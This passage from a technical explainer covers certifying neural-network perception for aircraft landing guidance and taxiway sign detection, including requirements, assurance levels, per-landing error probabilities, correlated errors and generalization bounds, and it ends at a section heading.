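Balduzzi and colleagues give sample requirements for the software item that contains the runway extractor. The table combines some of these, slightly reworded, with three invented ones.

| Kind | The estimator shall... | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Software | load a network of up to 50 layers | Daedalean study |
| Software | complete one run of the network in less than 5 ms | Daedalean study |
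| Hardware | detect corrupted weights in memory before each flight | Invented |
| Data (interface) | output the runway's geometry with its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty | Daedalean study |
| Data (conditions) | identify runways between 560 m and 3.7 km away | Daedalean study |
| Data (conditions) | identify runways in images with brightness between 30 and 140 and contrast between 25 and 95 | Daedalean study |
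| Data (performance) | misestimate the left-right angle by more than 1° on no more than a stated fraction of approaches | Invented |
| Data (performance) | report an uncertainty that accounts for its error on at least a stated fraction of approaches | Invented |

The software requirements are easy to check. At six images a second, the network has 167 ms to process each one. The four networks in the ensemble would need only 20 ms in total, even if they ran one after another.

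The performance requirements had to be invented because none of the study's sample requirements for this item limits the size of an error. One sample requires the output to correspond to a runway in the image but doesn't specify how closely. Balduzzi and colleagues list the right quantities at system level, but without values. These quantities include the precision of the pose at different stages of the approach and the probability that the output remains valid when the guidance error exceeds a certain size. The fault tree needs that probability for undetected erroneous guidance, and the developers would have to turn it into a limit on the network's own errors.

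The data requirements also have to match the operational design domain, even though they specify the brightness and contrast of the image and the domain specifies conditions in the world, such as the height of the sun. The prototype's camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 ms, so in poor light its images looked darker than the scene did to a person. On an evening approach, the sun could be more than 5° above the horizon while the image was darker than the lower brightness limit. The aircraft would then be inside the domain, but the network would not be required to find the runway. The developers could extend the brightness range, restrict the domain or require a monitor to withdraw the guidance.

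According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to base requirements on measurable characteristics of the model. These include how closely its output matches the development data, its expected error on new inputs and the confidence in that estimate. They also include its sensitivity to small input changes, its behaviour inside and outside the design domain, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The Daedalean samples address the range of inputs but set no limit on expected error or sensitivity. A sensitivity limit could require, for example, that a slight blur change the estimated angle by no more than 0.2°.

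### The W-shaped process

The hardware and software requirements follow the ordinary V-shaped process. For the data requirements, EASA and Daedalean developed a W-shaped process of learning assurance, which extends development assurance to errors made in training. Engineers work down to a trained network and verify it, then work down again to its installed version and verify that. Balduzzi and colleagues describe nine steps:

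1. Requirements management: engineers justify the use of a network and write the requirements for its item.
2. Data management: they define the operating conditions, collect and label images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. Daedalean used more than 200,000 labelled real images, which at about 20 seconds each represent some 1,100 hours of labelling, and more than 30,000 synthetic images.
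3. Learning process management: before training starts, they choose the error measures, target values, candidate network designs and training settings.
4. Model training: they train several candidates, compare them on the validation set and choose one. They may not use the test set.
5. Learning process verification: they run the chosen network on the test set and look for patterns in its errors, which the safety assessment then uses.
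6. Model implementation: they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Inference model verification and integration: they repeat the evaluation on the converted network, check its speed and memory use, and study how its errors pass through the filter and other software.
8. Independent data and learning verification: they confirm that the test images stayed out of training and that the data match the requirements.
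9. Requirements verification: they test the item against all its requirements, in both normal and abnormal conditions.

Keeping validation and test images separate matters because developers may compare dozens of candidates on the validation set. The best-scoring candidate may have suited those images by luck, so its score is likely to be too favourable. A test set that played no part in the choice gives a fairer estimate of its performance.

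Daedalean omitted the test set from its study because the prototype was still in design. One of its validation sets came from runways absent from the training data, which makes it a useful check on performance at new airports. But the developers could consult the results on this set while choosing a network, so it is a weaker check than the process requires.

### What the process adds to DO-178C

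In the same report, Balduzzi and colleagues compare the W-shaped process with DO-178C's objectives. Configuration management, quality assurance and the review of high-level requirements carry over without new kinds of evidence. The main additions are elsewhere:

| Activity | Evidence for ordinary software | Additional evidence for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan for Software Aspects of Certification | Plan for Learning Aspects of Certification, data management plan |
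| Development | Detailed requirements and source code | Datasets, network design and trained weights |
| Verification of the code | Code review and automated analysis | Analysis of robustness and of performance on new data |
| Testing | Results of test cases on the target computer | Test-set results on both the training and target computers |
| Coverage | Share of the code that the tests exercised | How well the test images cover the required conditions |

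For ordinary software, engineers measure test coverage by checking which parts of the code their tests exercise. An unexercised part may indicate a missing test or code that serves no requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every image exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test could achieve 100% coverage. Engineers therefore have to measure coverage of the operating conditions instead. This is less conclusive because a program has a finite number of branches, whereas nobody can list every way runway scenes differ. A test set could cover every required combination of distance, weather and season and still contain no runway with fresh tyre marks across its threshold.

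Tracing a mistake to its source is also harder. No single weight implements a requirement as a line of code does, so developers trace how they produced the network instead. Daedalean permanently stores every recording, label file, dataset and trained model, along with a digital fingerprint of each one and of the files it was made from. If an inspector finds a batch of wrongly labelled runways, the developers can identify every network trained on them, but not which weights the bad labels affected, so they would probably have to retrain each network.

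### Development assurance levels

The development assurance level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of them need an independent check. Balduzzi and colleagues assign these levels to the three functions of the landing system:

| Function | Advisory use | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a runway | D | D |
| Providing landing guidance | C | A |
| Monitoring the system | C | A |

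Each function receives the level for its worst failure condition in the hazard tables, so guidance and monitoring move from level C to level A when there is no pilot.

The detection function stays at level D, although the fault tree includes locking onto the wrong target as a cause of wrong guidance. The detection function passes a cropped image to the guidance function, which starts by processing an image "assumed to contain a runway". In autonomous use, the level A guidance function therefore depends on an unchecked assumption about the output of a level D function. If the detector chooses a taxiway, even good guidance software will accurately guide the aircraft towards that taxiway.

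The pilot or another system chooses between parallel runways, but this removes only part of the risk. The landing system still has to match the chosen runway to the correct box in the image, and under its operating requirements it must not mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for the target.

In advisory use, the gap is only one level. The pilot may notice the wrong target, but the major rating already depends on the pilot's check, so that check cannot also justify level D for detection.

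### When independence permits a lower level

Under ARP4754, a function can have a lower level than a failure condition would otherwise require if the condition occurs only when another, independent function also has an error. If a catastrophic condition requires errors in two such functions, ARP4754A, the edition in use at the time of the Daedalean study, lets developers assign level A to one and at least level C to the other, or level B to both. Neither function may have a lower level than its own worst effects require. The 2023 edition, ARP4754B, keeps the principle that independence can justify a lower level.

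Suppose an autonomous aircraft crashes only if the detector locks onto a taxiway and the monitor fails to recognise the mistake. The monitoring function is already at level A, so detection could be at level C if the two were independent, but not at level D. So even an excellent independent monitor would not justify the level in the Daedalean table as long as a detection error can contribute to a catastrophic condition.

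Independence requires functions different enough that one mistaken requirement is unlikely to affect both, and items different enough that their developers are unlikely to introduce the same error into both. A monitor that checks the aircraft's position against the same runway database is not independent with respect to errors in that database. Two networks trained on the same images may not be independent either. Paul and colleagues, citing the FAA, compare the algorithm that a network learns from its training data to the low-level requirements of ordinary software. On that view, two networks with the same training images share some of their requirements, even if different teams designed them.

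The rule could in principle make autonomous guidance easier to certify. With a conventional monitor at level A, the guidance network might be allowed at level C. EASA would consider a network at level C but initially excludes networks at level A. Daedalean's table, however, assigns level A to both functions.

Cima and colleagues argue against such a reduction. They would assign a single "high (relative)" level to the network, the tracking and filtering software, and the check for unfamiliar images as a group. A separate safety monitor that limits the system's behaviour could not lower that level. They treat the check for unfamiliar images as an essential part of the case for the network's performance, so it cannot also count as a backup safeguard against the network's errors.

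The report leaves open whether future work could justify some credit for a separate monitor. Its position does not bind applicants. The public version omits the section that assigns levels in the report's example, a system for detecting other aircraft, so it is unclear which level the network would get or how a truly independent sensor would be treated.

Bezzecchi and colleagues give a similar but narrower account of EASA's policy, which does not allow a lower level merely because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. A manufacturer therefore could not argue that the extractor deserves a lower level because it estimates only six numbers, but the policy does not settle whether an independent monitor would justify one. The manufacturer would have to persuade EASA that the monitor's independence justified level C. Otherwise, the network would remain at a level that EASA does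 not yet accept.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA is still developing its guidance for Europe project by project. It describes Issue 02 of its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The agency can apply these objectives to a particular aircraft through a Certification Review Item, which records the terms for that project. The paper covers assistance to humans (Level 1) and human–AI teaming (Level 2), but leaves advanced automation (Level 3) to later guidance. A landing guidance system that no pilot supervises would therefore fall outside the paper's scope, even if its network had a low assurance level.

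The formal European rules are to come from EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The notice is a consultation draft and is not binding. Applicants can use it to see what EASA intends, but its contents may change before adoption.

The joint standard ARP6983/ED-324 is meant to give European and American applicants a common method. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported before the end of 2025 that its first release was due in mid-2026 and would cover only items at levels C and D. The working group had not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. Such a release would suit advisory landing guidance at level C but not autonomous guidance at level A. After publication, each regulator would still have to recognise the standard before it became an accepted means of compliance.

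EASA was concerned that the draft might arrive too late for the rulemaking required by the EU's AI Act, and wanted it to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft. The FAA objected to the draft's emphasis on the development process and wanted more attention to evaluating the finished model. For the landing estimator, this means a manufacturer could complete every step of the W-shaped process and still have to show the FAA separately how accurate, sensitive and reliable the installed network is.

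The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours starting with functions of low criticality and using existing rules where they work. For new questions, the FAA agrees on a means of compliance with each applicant through an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report one approved example, a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. (Cofer works for Collins.) The company submitted the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. The FAA accepted the resulting method for a level D function, but did not treat the network being only one part of the software as a reason to relax the requirements.

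This precedent is useful for the paperwork but limited for landing. A pilot can consider a recommended cruising altitude for several minutes, and a poor recommendation may only waste fuel. A pilot has less time to respond to wrong landing guidance, and even the advisory version requires level C.

### The Overarching Properties approach

Paul and colleagues explore another route in their study of the runway alignment system, which they assume to be at level A. Developers using this approach argue that the finished product has three Overarching Properties, and provide evidence for each premise of the argument. The properties are:

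- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want.
- Correctness: the implementation follows that definition under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as the basis for an alternative means of compliance. The July 2026 study is research and does not state FAA policy. It proposes a hybrid arrangement in which the properties cover the network and its input filter, while conventional components can continue to follow DO-178C or DO-254.

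Its sample requirements form a chain from the system to the training data, plus one for the computer that receives the network's output:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The perception unit computes the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing |
| High-level | The network computes this angle when it receives a filtered image |
| Low-level | The training data include artificially altered images that exercise all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output |
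| Downstream | The flight management computer announces a failure if all three sets of steering data disagree for ten consecutive cycles |

The low-level requirement is a data requirement of the kind Balduzzi and colleagues describe. Paul and colleagues link it directly to the hazard of misleading steering data, so a reviewer can see why the altered images are necessary. The requirement would be hard to verify without an agreed list of variations, because two teams that know of different variations could reach different conclusions about the same dataset.

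These examples are also incomplete for a level A system. They set no maximum error, and they mention only the aircraft's angle to the runway, although the network also estimates its distance from the centreline. A network that always gave the correct angle but placed the aircraft 20 m too far to the left could meet every requirement above. The downstream requirement does not specify how large a disagreement must be or how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle lasted one second, the warning would take ten seconds, during which an aircraft rolling at 50 m/s would travel 500 m.

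Innocuity is the hardest property to establish. In ordinary software, engineers can look for code that serves no requirement, but nobody can separate the necessary parts of a neural network from the unnecessary ones. Paul and colleagues instead assess how the network could fail. For each failure they identify, a requirement on the network or on a downstream component must reduce the risk. For example, the network may misread blurred or tilted images, so its training data must include them. It may also give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has not seen before, so the flight management computer must be able to detect the error.

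From this they conclude that no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect. The conclusion follows only if they have found every relevant failure, which they concede is hard to prove for systems in real-world conditions. The argument also depends on the downstream requirements being strong enough, and the disagreement rule would miss an error that all three networks share.

The two approaches require much of the same evidence. Both require separate data for development and final verification, and both require tests of the network before and after installation. The W-shaped process gives developers a sequence of steps, while the Overarching Properties let them choose their methods if they can support the premises. That freedom could suit new techniques, and it partly addresses the FAA's concern about judging the process instead of the product. However, the applicant and the regulator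 have more to negotiate, including what counts as enough evidence at level A.

The study does not test how much evidence would be enough. Its example network learned from simulated images of one runway, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The network's mean squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. Paul and colleagues use the network to work out the structure of a safety argument and do not claim that it meets level A.

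## How does an error rate per image become a probability per landing?

A fault tree needs the probability of wrong guidance on a landing, but engineers test a network one image at a time. Pai gives the clearest published conversion between the two, using a system that warns taxiing crews of restricted areas. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system as a case study, and Pai changed parts of that analysis. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a network checks each image for a No Entry sign, and ordinary software combines the results from several images before confirming a sign.

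### Twelve images of one sign

The pilot is already looking out for signs, so a missing alert is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. The analysis assumes two signs per flight, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 m during the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 m while braking. The system has to detect signs from at most 85 m away, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. In that time the network processes twelve images. The software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, consecutive or not, so the system misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more.

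Pai treats the twelve results as independent, each with the same miss probability p. A particular arrangement of i misses and 12 − i detections then has the probability pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ. Multiplying by the number of such arrangements and adding up the cases gives the binomial sum:

Probability of missing the sign = sum from i = 7 to 12 of [arrangements with i misses × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ]

For a network that misses one image in ten, the terms are:

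| Images missed | Arrangements | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 to 12 | 299 | 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 or more | 1,586 | 5.02 × 10⁻⁵ |

The result, about 5 in 100,000, is a quarter of the limit. The sum reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing and a generalization error of at most 0.124, so the network can do somewhat worse in service than in the test.

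The number of detections needed for confirmation is a design choice. Requiring fewer makes the system more tolerant of misses but more prone to false alarms. The last column below assumes a network that wrongly detects a sign in 10% of images that contain none, with these errors again independent from image to image.

| Detections needed | Highest miss rate that meets the limit | Probability of a false alarm over twelve images |
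|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.083 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.172 | 4 × 10⁻³ |

Pai reads the limits for seven and five detections off a chart as 0.087 and 0.177. Both are slightly too high, because the formula gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ at those values instead of 2 × 10⁻⁴. He leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that this makes his requirements too optimistic. His fault tree puts missed signs and false detections in the same basic event, but his calculation allocates that event's entire probability budget to missed signs.

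### The 2024 version

By Pai's account, Dmitriev and colleagues required only five detections and used a Poisson distribution to calculate an allowable miss rate of up to 0.19. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial distribution well when there are many trials, each with a small probability. Here there are only twelve trials, and the network is allowed to miss almost one image in five. The Poisson distribution also gives some probability to thirteen misses in twelve images, which is impossible. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the binomial distribution was more precise. With their values, the binomial sum is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

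Pai also corrects the fault tree of Dmitriev and colleagues, who had treated a missed sign as a loss of the alert and counted only false alarms as malfunctions. He points out that the alert can be missing while both the braking system and the flight warning system are working, so he moves missed signs to the tree for malfunctions. This does not change the limit, because loss and malfunction are both minor conditions in this system. It would matter more in autonomous landing, where an unannounced loss of guidance is hazardous and unannounced wrong guidance is catastrophic.

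### When the images fail together

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the system then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

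Some arrangements are even worse. At a miss rate of 0.1, the network misses 1.2 images per sign on average. If those misses always came in groups of exactly seven, just enough to prevent confirmation, the system would miss 1.2 / 7, or 17%, of signs. All four networks below have the same miss rate per image:

| How the misses are distributed | Share of signs missed |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.005% |
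| The network never detects 1% of signs, and its other misses are independent | 1% |
| All twelve images fail together | 10% |
| Always in groups of seven | 17% |

To meet the limit for any distribution of misses, the network could miss at most about 1.2 images in 10,000. That is more than 800 times stricter than Pai's requirement.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but replies that he uses the binomial model only to set requirements. He says engineers must verify those requirements by testing the system on realistic sequences of related images, not by using the model. He adds that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. He concludes from this that any network verified to meet the requirements will also meet the safety objective.

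The second network in the table is a counterexample to this conclusion if "the requirements" means the limits per image. It misses 10% of images, which Pai allows, but it also misses 1% of signs, fifty times his limit of 2 in 10,000. The conclusion holds if engineers also verify that the system stays below that limit, which is his top-level requirement. But that requirement only restates the objective, and verifying it means counting missed signs instead of missed images.

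The limit per image is not necessary either. A network that always missed the first three images, when the sign is farthest away, and detected the sign in the other nine would have a miss rate of 25% but still confirm every sign.

Pai also requires that the share of misses in a set of twelve images be at most 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. If this cap applied to every set, no sign could have more than two misses. That would rule out the second network, but also the network with independent misses, which misses three or more images for 11% of signs. If the cap applied only to the average over many signs, it would be looser than the 0.1 he already requires.

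So the miss rate of 0.1 is a reasonable target for designers, but the figure for the fault tree has to be measured over whole encounters with signs. This evidence is harder to collect, because 12,000 images of 1,000 signs may provide little more information than 1,000 independent trials.

### Losing track of a runway

The Visual Landing System makes a similar decision when its tracker drops a runway after a run of missed detections. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate how often this would happen over five minutes if the detector missed 10% of images. At six images a second, five minutes contain 1,800 images. A run of k misses can start at almost any of them, provided the image before it was a detection, so the probability is approximately:

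Probability of losing the track = 1,800 × 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ

This gives a probability of losing the track of 0.016 if the tracker drops the runway after five consecutive misses, and about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it waits for ten. Waiting for five more misses appears to make a lost track 100,000 times less likely, but the system may then extrapolate the runway's position for 1.7 seconds instead of 0.8.

The guided part of a landing takes about 68 seconds at 90 knots, much less than five minutes, and covers some 400 images. For 400 images, the same formula gives a probability per landing of about 0.004 for five misses and 4 × 10⁻⁸ for ten.

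These figures assume independent misses. Balduzzi and colleagues make that assumption for simplicity and say that a complete assessment would include correlations. They did measure correlation in the errors of the extractor, the network that estimates the runway's geometry. They used the integrated autocorrelation time, which indicates how far apart two images must be before their errors are practically unrelated:

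Correlation time = 1 + 2 × (sum of the correlations between errors 1, 2, 3, ... images apart)

Dividing the result by six converts it from images to seconds. The correlation times for the five reported quantities, averaged over the real approaches in the training data, were between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds. On one approach to an airport in the validation data, they ranged from 0.6 seconds for the left-right angle to 6 seconds for the inclination angle. Three seconds is eighteen images, so the extractor's errors typically last longer than the ten images the tracker would wait.

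The detector is a different network with a different task, so its misses need not last the same three seconds. But both networks use the same camera, and haze or low sun can affect both for many seconds.

In a simple model of such persistence, the detector's misses come in spells, and every spell has the same chance of ending at each image. A correlation time of three seconds then corresponds to spells of ten or eleven images on average. With a miss rate of 10%, five minutes would contain about seventeen spells, and about 40% of them would last ten images or more, long enough for the tracker to lose the runway. This would happen about seven times in five minutes. If misses were independent, it would happen in one five-minute period out of six million.

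Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that could lead to these different results. One is an isolated glitch, where changing a single pixel might be enough to correct the output. The next image differs slightly, so the error probably disappears. The other is a persistent error, which occurs where the network had too little training data or the task is harder, so the next image is likely to produce an error too. A rule that waits for several images protects well against glitches but poorly against persistent errors.

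Balduzzi and colleagues make the same distinction for false detections. If spurious detections appear at random places in the image, several in a row will rarely line up into a plausible track. They put an upper bound on the probability that all of them fall within one small region:

Probability of a false track ≤ (region's share of the image × false detection rate)ⁿ

Here n is the number of detections needed to start a track. With a region covering 1% of the image, a false detection rate of 10% and five detections, the bound is 10⁻¹⁵. However, the bound does not apply when the detector repeatedly mistakes the same stretch of road for a runway. The false detections that Balduzzi and colleagues observed on the 2021 test flights were all of this persistent kind.

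### Errors that pass through the filter

The extractor's errors vary in size, so counting misses is not enough. The pose converter turns the error into metres, the Kalman filter reduces it, and the guidance is wrong if the remaining error exceeds the allowed limit. How much the filter removes depends mainly on how long the error lasts.

In a simplified filter for height, let the weight K given to each measurement stay at 0.2, and let the filter predict the aircraft's movement perfectly. Each new image then changes the error in the height estimate as follows:

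New error = 0.8 × old error + 0.2 × measurement error

If a single measurement is 6 m too high, the filter's estimate becomes 1.2 m too high, and this error shrinks by a fifth with each later image. If the measurements stay 6 m too high for three seconds, the error in the estimate grows to 5.9 m.

The same difference appears with random errors. The table assumes normally distributed measurement errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6 m, and a height limit of 10 m. In the middle row, the correlation weakens by a constant factor from one image to the next.

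| How long errors persist | Standard deviation after filtering | Chance that the error exceeds 10 m at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every image | 2.0 m | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Correlation time of 3 seconds | 4.9 m | 4% |
| Constant throughout the approach | 6.0 m | 10% |

The network's single-image accuracy is the same in all three rows. The filter's uncertainty estimate is also the same, about 2.7 m, because the filter assumes that errors are independent. When errors are persistent, this estimate is only about half the true uncertainty, and another part of the system that relied on it would underestimate the error.

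The filter also assumes that errors average zero, which is hard to confirm. The usual guarantee for a trained network is an upper limit on its average error. Cima and colleagues note that this guarantee cannot show that errors average zero, because the limit is always above zero. If the network has a systematic error, they recommend correcting the training data or finding the conditions in which the error occurs and dealing with those separately. The assumption can then be tested statistically.

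The assumption that errors are normally distributed is another weak point. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the extractor's errors, divided by their predicted standard deviations, were approximately normal, deviating mostly at the extremes. Such deviations hardly affect an average, but the chance of exceeding a limit five standard deviations away depends entirely on the extremes.

### Simulating whole approaches

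The real pose converter and filter are too complicated for a formula as simple as the one above, so Balduzzi and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random errors. It has four steps:

1. Choose a flight path and calculate the six correct image numbers for each moment.
2. Add a random error to each number, drawn from the distribution measured for the extractor.
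3. Convert the results to poses and run them through the filter.
4. Compare the filtered poses with the true flight path, then repeat with new errors.

This method can produce a probability per landing directly. The analyst counts the simulated approaches on which the error exceeds its limit at any point and divides by the total number of approaches. The method also accounts for the different effects that the same angular error has at different positions. The simulation needs no images, so each additional run takes almost no computing time.

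Balduzzi and colleagues also tried replacing the Kalman filter with a simple moving average over two seconds, which left some outliers on the curved approach. They ran their straight and curved approaches only twenty times each, and they say a complete analysis would use a very large number of approaches. Twenty runs without a large error are far too few to support a probability such as 10⁻⁵.

More runs would not correct the errors fed into the simulation, though. Besides drawing a separate error for every image, Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of the validation data from which they took the error distribution. The extractor's errors on that runway were clearly biased, probably because of a lack of training data, and including them would have shifted the simulated glide path up or down. Leaving it out made the illustration cleaner, but the filter cannot remove a persistent bias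 at an unfamiliar runway. A million runs with the remaining errors would give a precise estimate, but only for a network without that bias.

Persistence is easier to add. For a correlation time of three seconds at six images a second, the analyst could draw each error from the previous one:

New error = 0.89 × previous error + 0.45 × fresh random error

This makes the errors last longer without changing their overall size. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest including correlation in the analysis, investigating what causes it, or using a filter designed for correlated errors. For the biased runway, the simulation could choose a runway at random and apply that runway's average error throughout the approach.

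### From landings to flight hours

A network that is wrong on one image in 1,000 and processes six images a second would make about 22 errors per hour. This rate is of little use for judging safety, because the number of dangerous landings depends on how the errors are grouped and how many it takes to cause harm.

The guided part of a landing contains about 400 images. If one wrong image were enough to endanger the aircraft and errors were independent, about a third of landings would be dangerous. If the errors were instead concentrated on a few approaches where every image was wrong, only one landing in 1,000 would be dangerous. Assuming independence is therefore pessimistic when a single error can endanger the aircraft, but optimistic when it takes a long run of errors, as it does with a tracker or filter.

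The units in the braking example are easy to confuse. Its budget is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, or 10⁻⁴ per flight hour for the assumed four-hour flight, which is a tenth of the limit for a minor condition. Dividing the budget by two signs gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. This is the right figure to compare with the binomial sum, because the sum covers twelve images of one sign. Pai, however, calls 2 × 10⁻⁴ a limit per flight or per taxi operation. If it applied to a whole flight with two signs, each sign would be allowed only 10⁻⁴, and the limiting miss rate would fall from 0.124 to 0.111, which his requirement of 0.1 would still satisfy.

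For landing guidance, the analyst should calculate a probability per landing and convert it to a probability per flight hour only at the end. If wrong guidance has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per landing, averaging over a four-hour flight gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The FAA's rule of dividing by one hour gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

A small training aircraft can make six landings in an hour. If each has a 2 × 10⁻⁶ probability of wrong guidance, the expected number of landings with wrong guidance is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, even if the errors are not independent. This is slightly above the large-aeroplane objective of 10⁻⁵ for a major condition.

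## How much testing would it take to support the probability?

An analyst who enters 10⁻⁵ per landing in a fault tree needs evidence that the true probability is no higher. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of independent trials. A million test images, several times as many as Daedalean labelled, would come from about 1,850 approaches. If the guidance was correct on every approach, the test would support an upper limit of about 1.6 in 1,000 per landing. Undetected wrong guidance has to be 160 times rarer than that in advisory use, and over a million times rarer in autonomous use.

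### Two kinds of generalization bound

A trained network usually does better on the images it learned from than on new ones. A generalization bound limits the difference:

With probability at least 1 − δ: error on new images ≤ error on the sample + ε

Here ε is the tolerance, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the statement false. The bound assumes that the sample images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions the aircraft will meet.

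Balduzzi and colleagues describe two ways to obtain such a bound. One uses the training images and a measure of the network's complexity, and the other uses images held out from training.

A bound from training images has to allow for the fact that the training process chose the network to suit those images. The simplest version counts the networks that training could have produced. If there are M of them, the number of images needed is:

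n ≥ ln(2M / δ) / (2ε²)

If a network has a million weights of 32 bits each, M is 2 to the power of 32 million. With a tolerance of 0.012 and a δ of 0.001, the formula then requires about 77 billion independent images. Daedalean had about 200,000 real ones. Researchers have found better measures of complexity, for example by compressing the trained network, but the resulting bounds are still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% for a network that classifies photographs, while the network scored 65% on held-out images.

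When engineers test one finished network on held-out images, M is 1 and the network's size no longer affects how many images they need. Even if they used those images to choose the best of 50 finished networks, the formula would require only about 40,000 images. However, a held-out bound does not explain why the network generalizes. Balduzzi and colleagues would therefore get the performance figure from held-out images and use complexity bounds to check for needlessly complex designs.

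### A sample size for the braking system

Pai uses the held-out formula, known as Hoeffding's inequality, for the network that detects No Entry signs. He sets δ to 0.001 and the tolerance to 0.012, half the gap between the miss rates he allows in testing (10%) and in service (12.4%):

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), which gives at least 26,393 images

If the network missed 10% of these images, engineers could be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate was below 11.2%.

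Pai calls the sample size a pessimistic worst case, because the inequality holds for any distribution of errors. The inequality allows for the largest possible variation in the results, which occurs at a miss rate of 50%, but results vary less when the miss rate is near 10%. The normal approximation, which he mentions as an alternative, would require only about 6,800 images.

He set δ to 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. But the objective limits how often a flight may go wrong, while δ is the chance that the engineers draw a wrong conclusion from the whole test.

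A bigger problem is that the images must be independent, and the twelve images of one sign are not. If each sign counts as a single trial, the test needs 26,393 signs, or about 13,200 flights with two signs each. That is almost enough data to test the fault tree's own requirement, which is to miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000. Showing this with 99.9% confidence would take about 34,500 signs without a miss.

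### The million images in the FAA report

Balduzzi and colleagues calculate held-out bounds for the runway extractor. They first divide each error by the standard deviation that the system reported for it. If the reported uncertainties were accurate, the results would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They measured both on the validation images, since they had no test set. They then calculated what the same values would prove if they had come from a million test images. Three of the six quantities are shown here:

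| Quantity | Measured mean | Range for the true mean | Measured standard deviation | Range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal position | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.570 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Left-right angle | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.646 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
| Distance to the threshold in the image | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.731 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

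The chance that any of the ranges is wrong is one in ten million if the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a true standard deviation below five. This calculation leaves out the runway with clearly biased errors.

Even without that runway, the ranges for four of the six means exclude zero. Balduzzi and colleagues still consider a mean of zero a valid assumption for the Kalman filter. The biases are small, at most about a third of the reported standard deviation, but the filter cannot remove them.

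The real validation data consisted of six sets of about 2,000 images each. With 12,000 images instead of a million, the ranges for the means would extend about 0.26 on either side instead of 0.03. Errors that persist from one image to the next would widen them further.

The choice of validation images also makes a large difference. Balduzzi and colleagues give these results for the left-right angle from a point partway through training:

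| Validation images | Median error | Error exceeded on 5% of images | Errors within the reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.1° | 1.0° | 87% |
| Real, picked at random from the training approaches | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
| Real, from runways absent from training | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |

If the errors were normally distributed and the reported uncertainties accurate, the last column would be about 68%. The images in the second row can be nearly identical to training images taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. If the aircraft were to land at new airports, a million such images would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

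### Why a limit on the spread does not exclude large errors

The fault tree needs the probability of a large error, but the bounds limit only the mean and standard deviation. For example, if the reported standard deviation for the left-right angle is 0.6°, an error of more than five standard deviations is over 3°, which would change a calculated height of 300 m by at least 100 m.

The bounds allow a standard deviation of up to 0.789 for this angle. Three distributions show what that could mean:

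| Distribution of the errors | Chance of an error above five reported standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Normal | About 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Normal, but ten times wider on 1% of images | About 3 × 10⁻³ |
| The worst distribution the bounds allow | About 2.5 × 10⁻² |

In the second row, the standard deviation is 0.5 on 99% of images and 5 on the rest. The combined standard deviation is 0.71, which is within the range. The measured errors departed from a normal distribution mainly at the extremes, so it is not safe to assume the first row applies. Engineers need to count how often large errors occur to estimate their probability.

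### Counting landings

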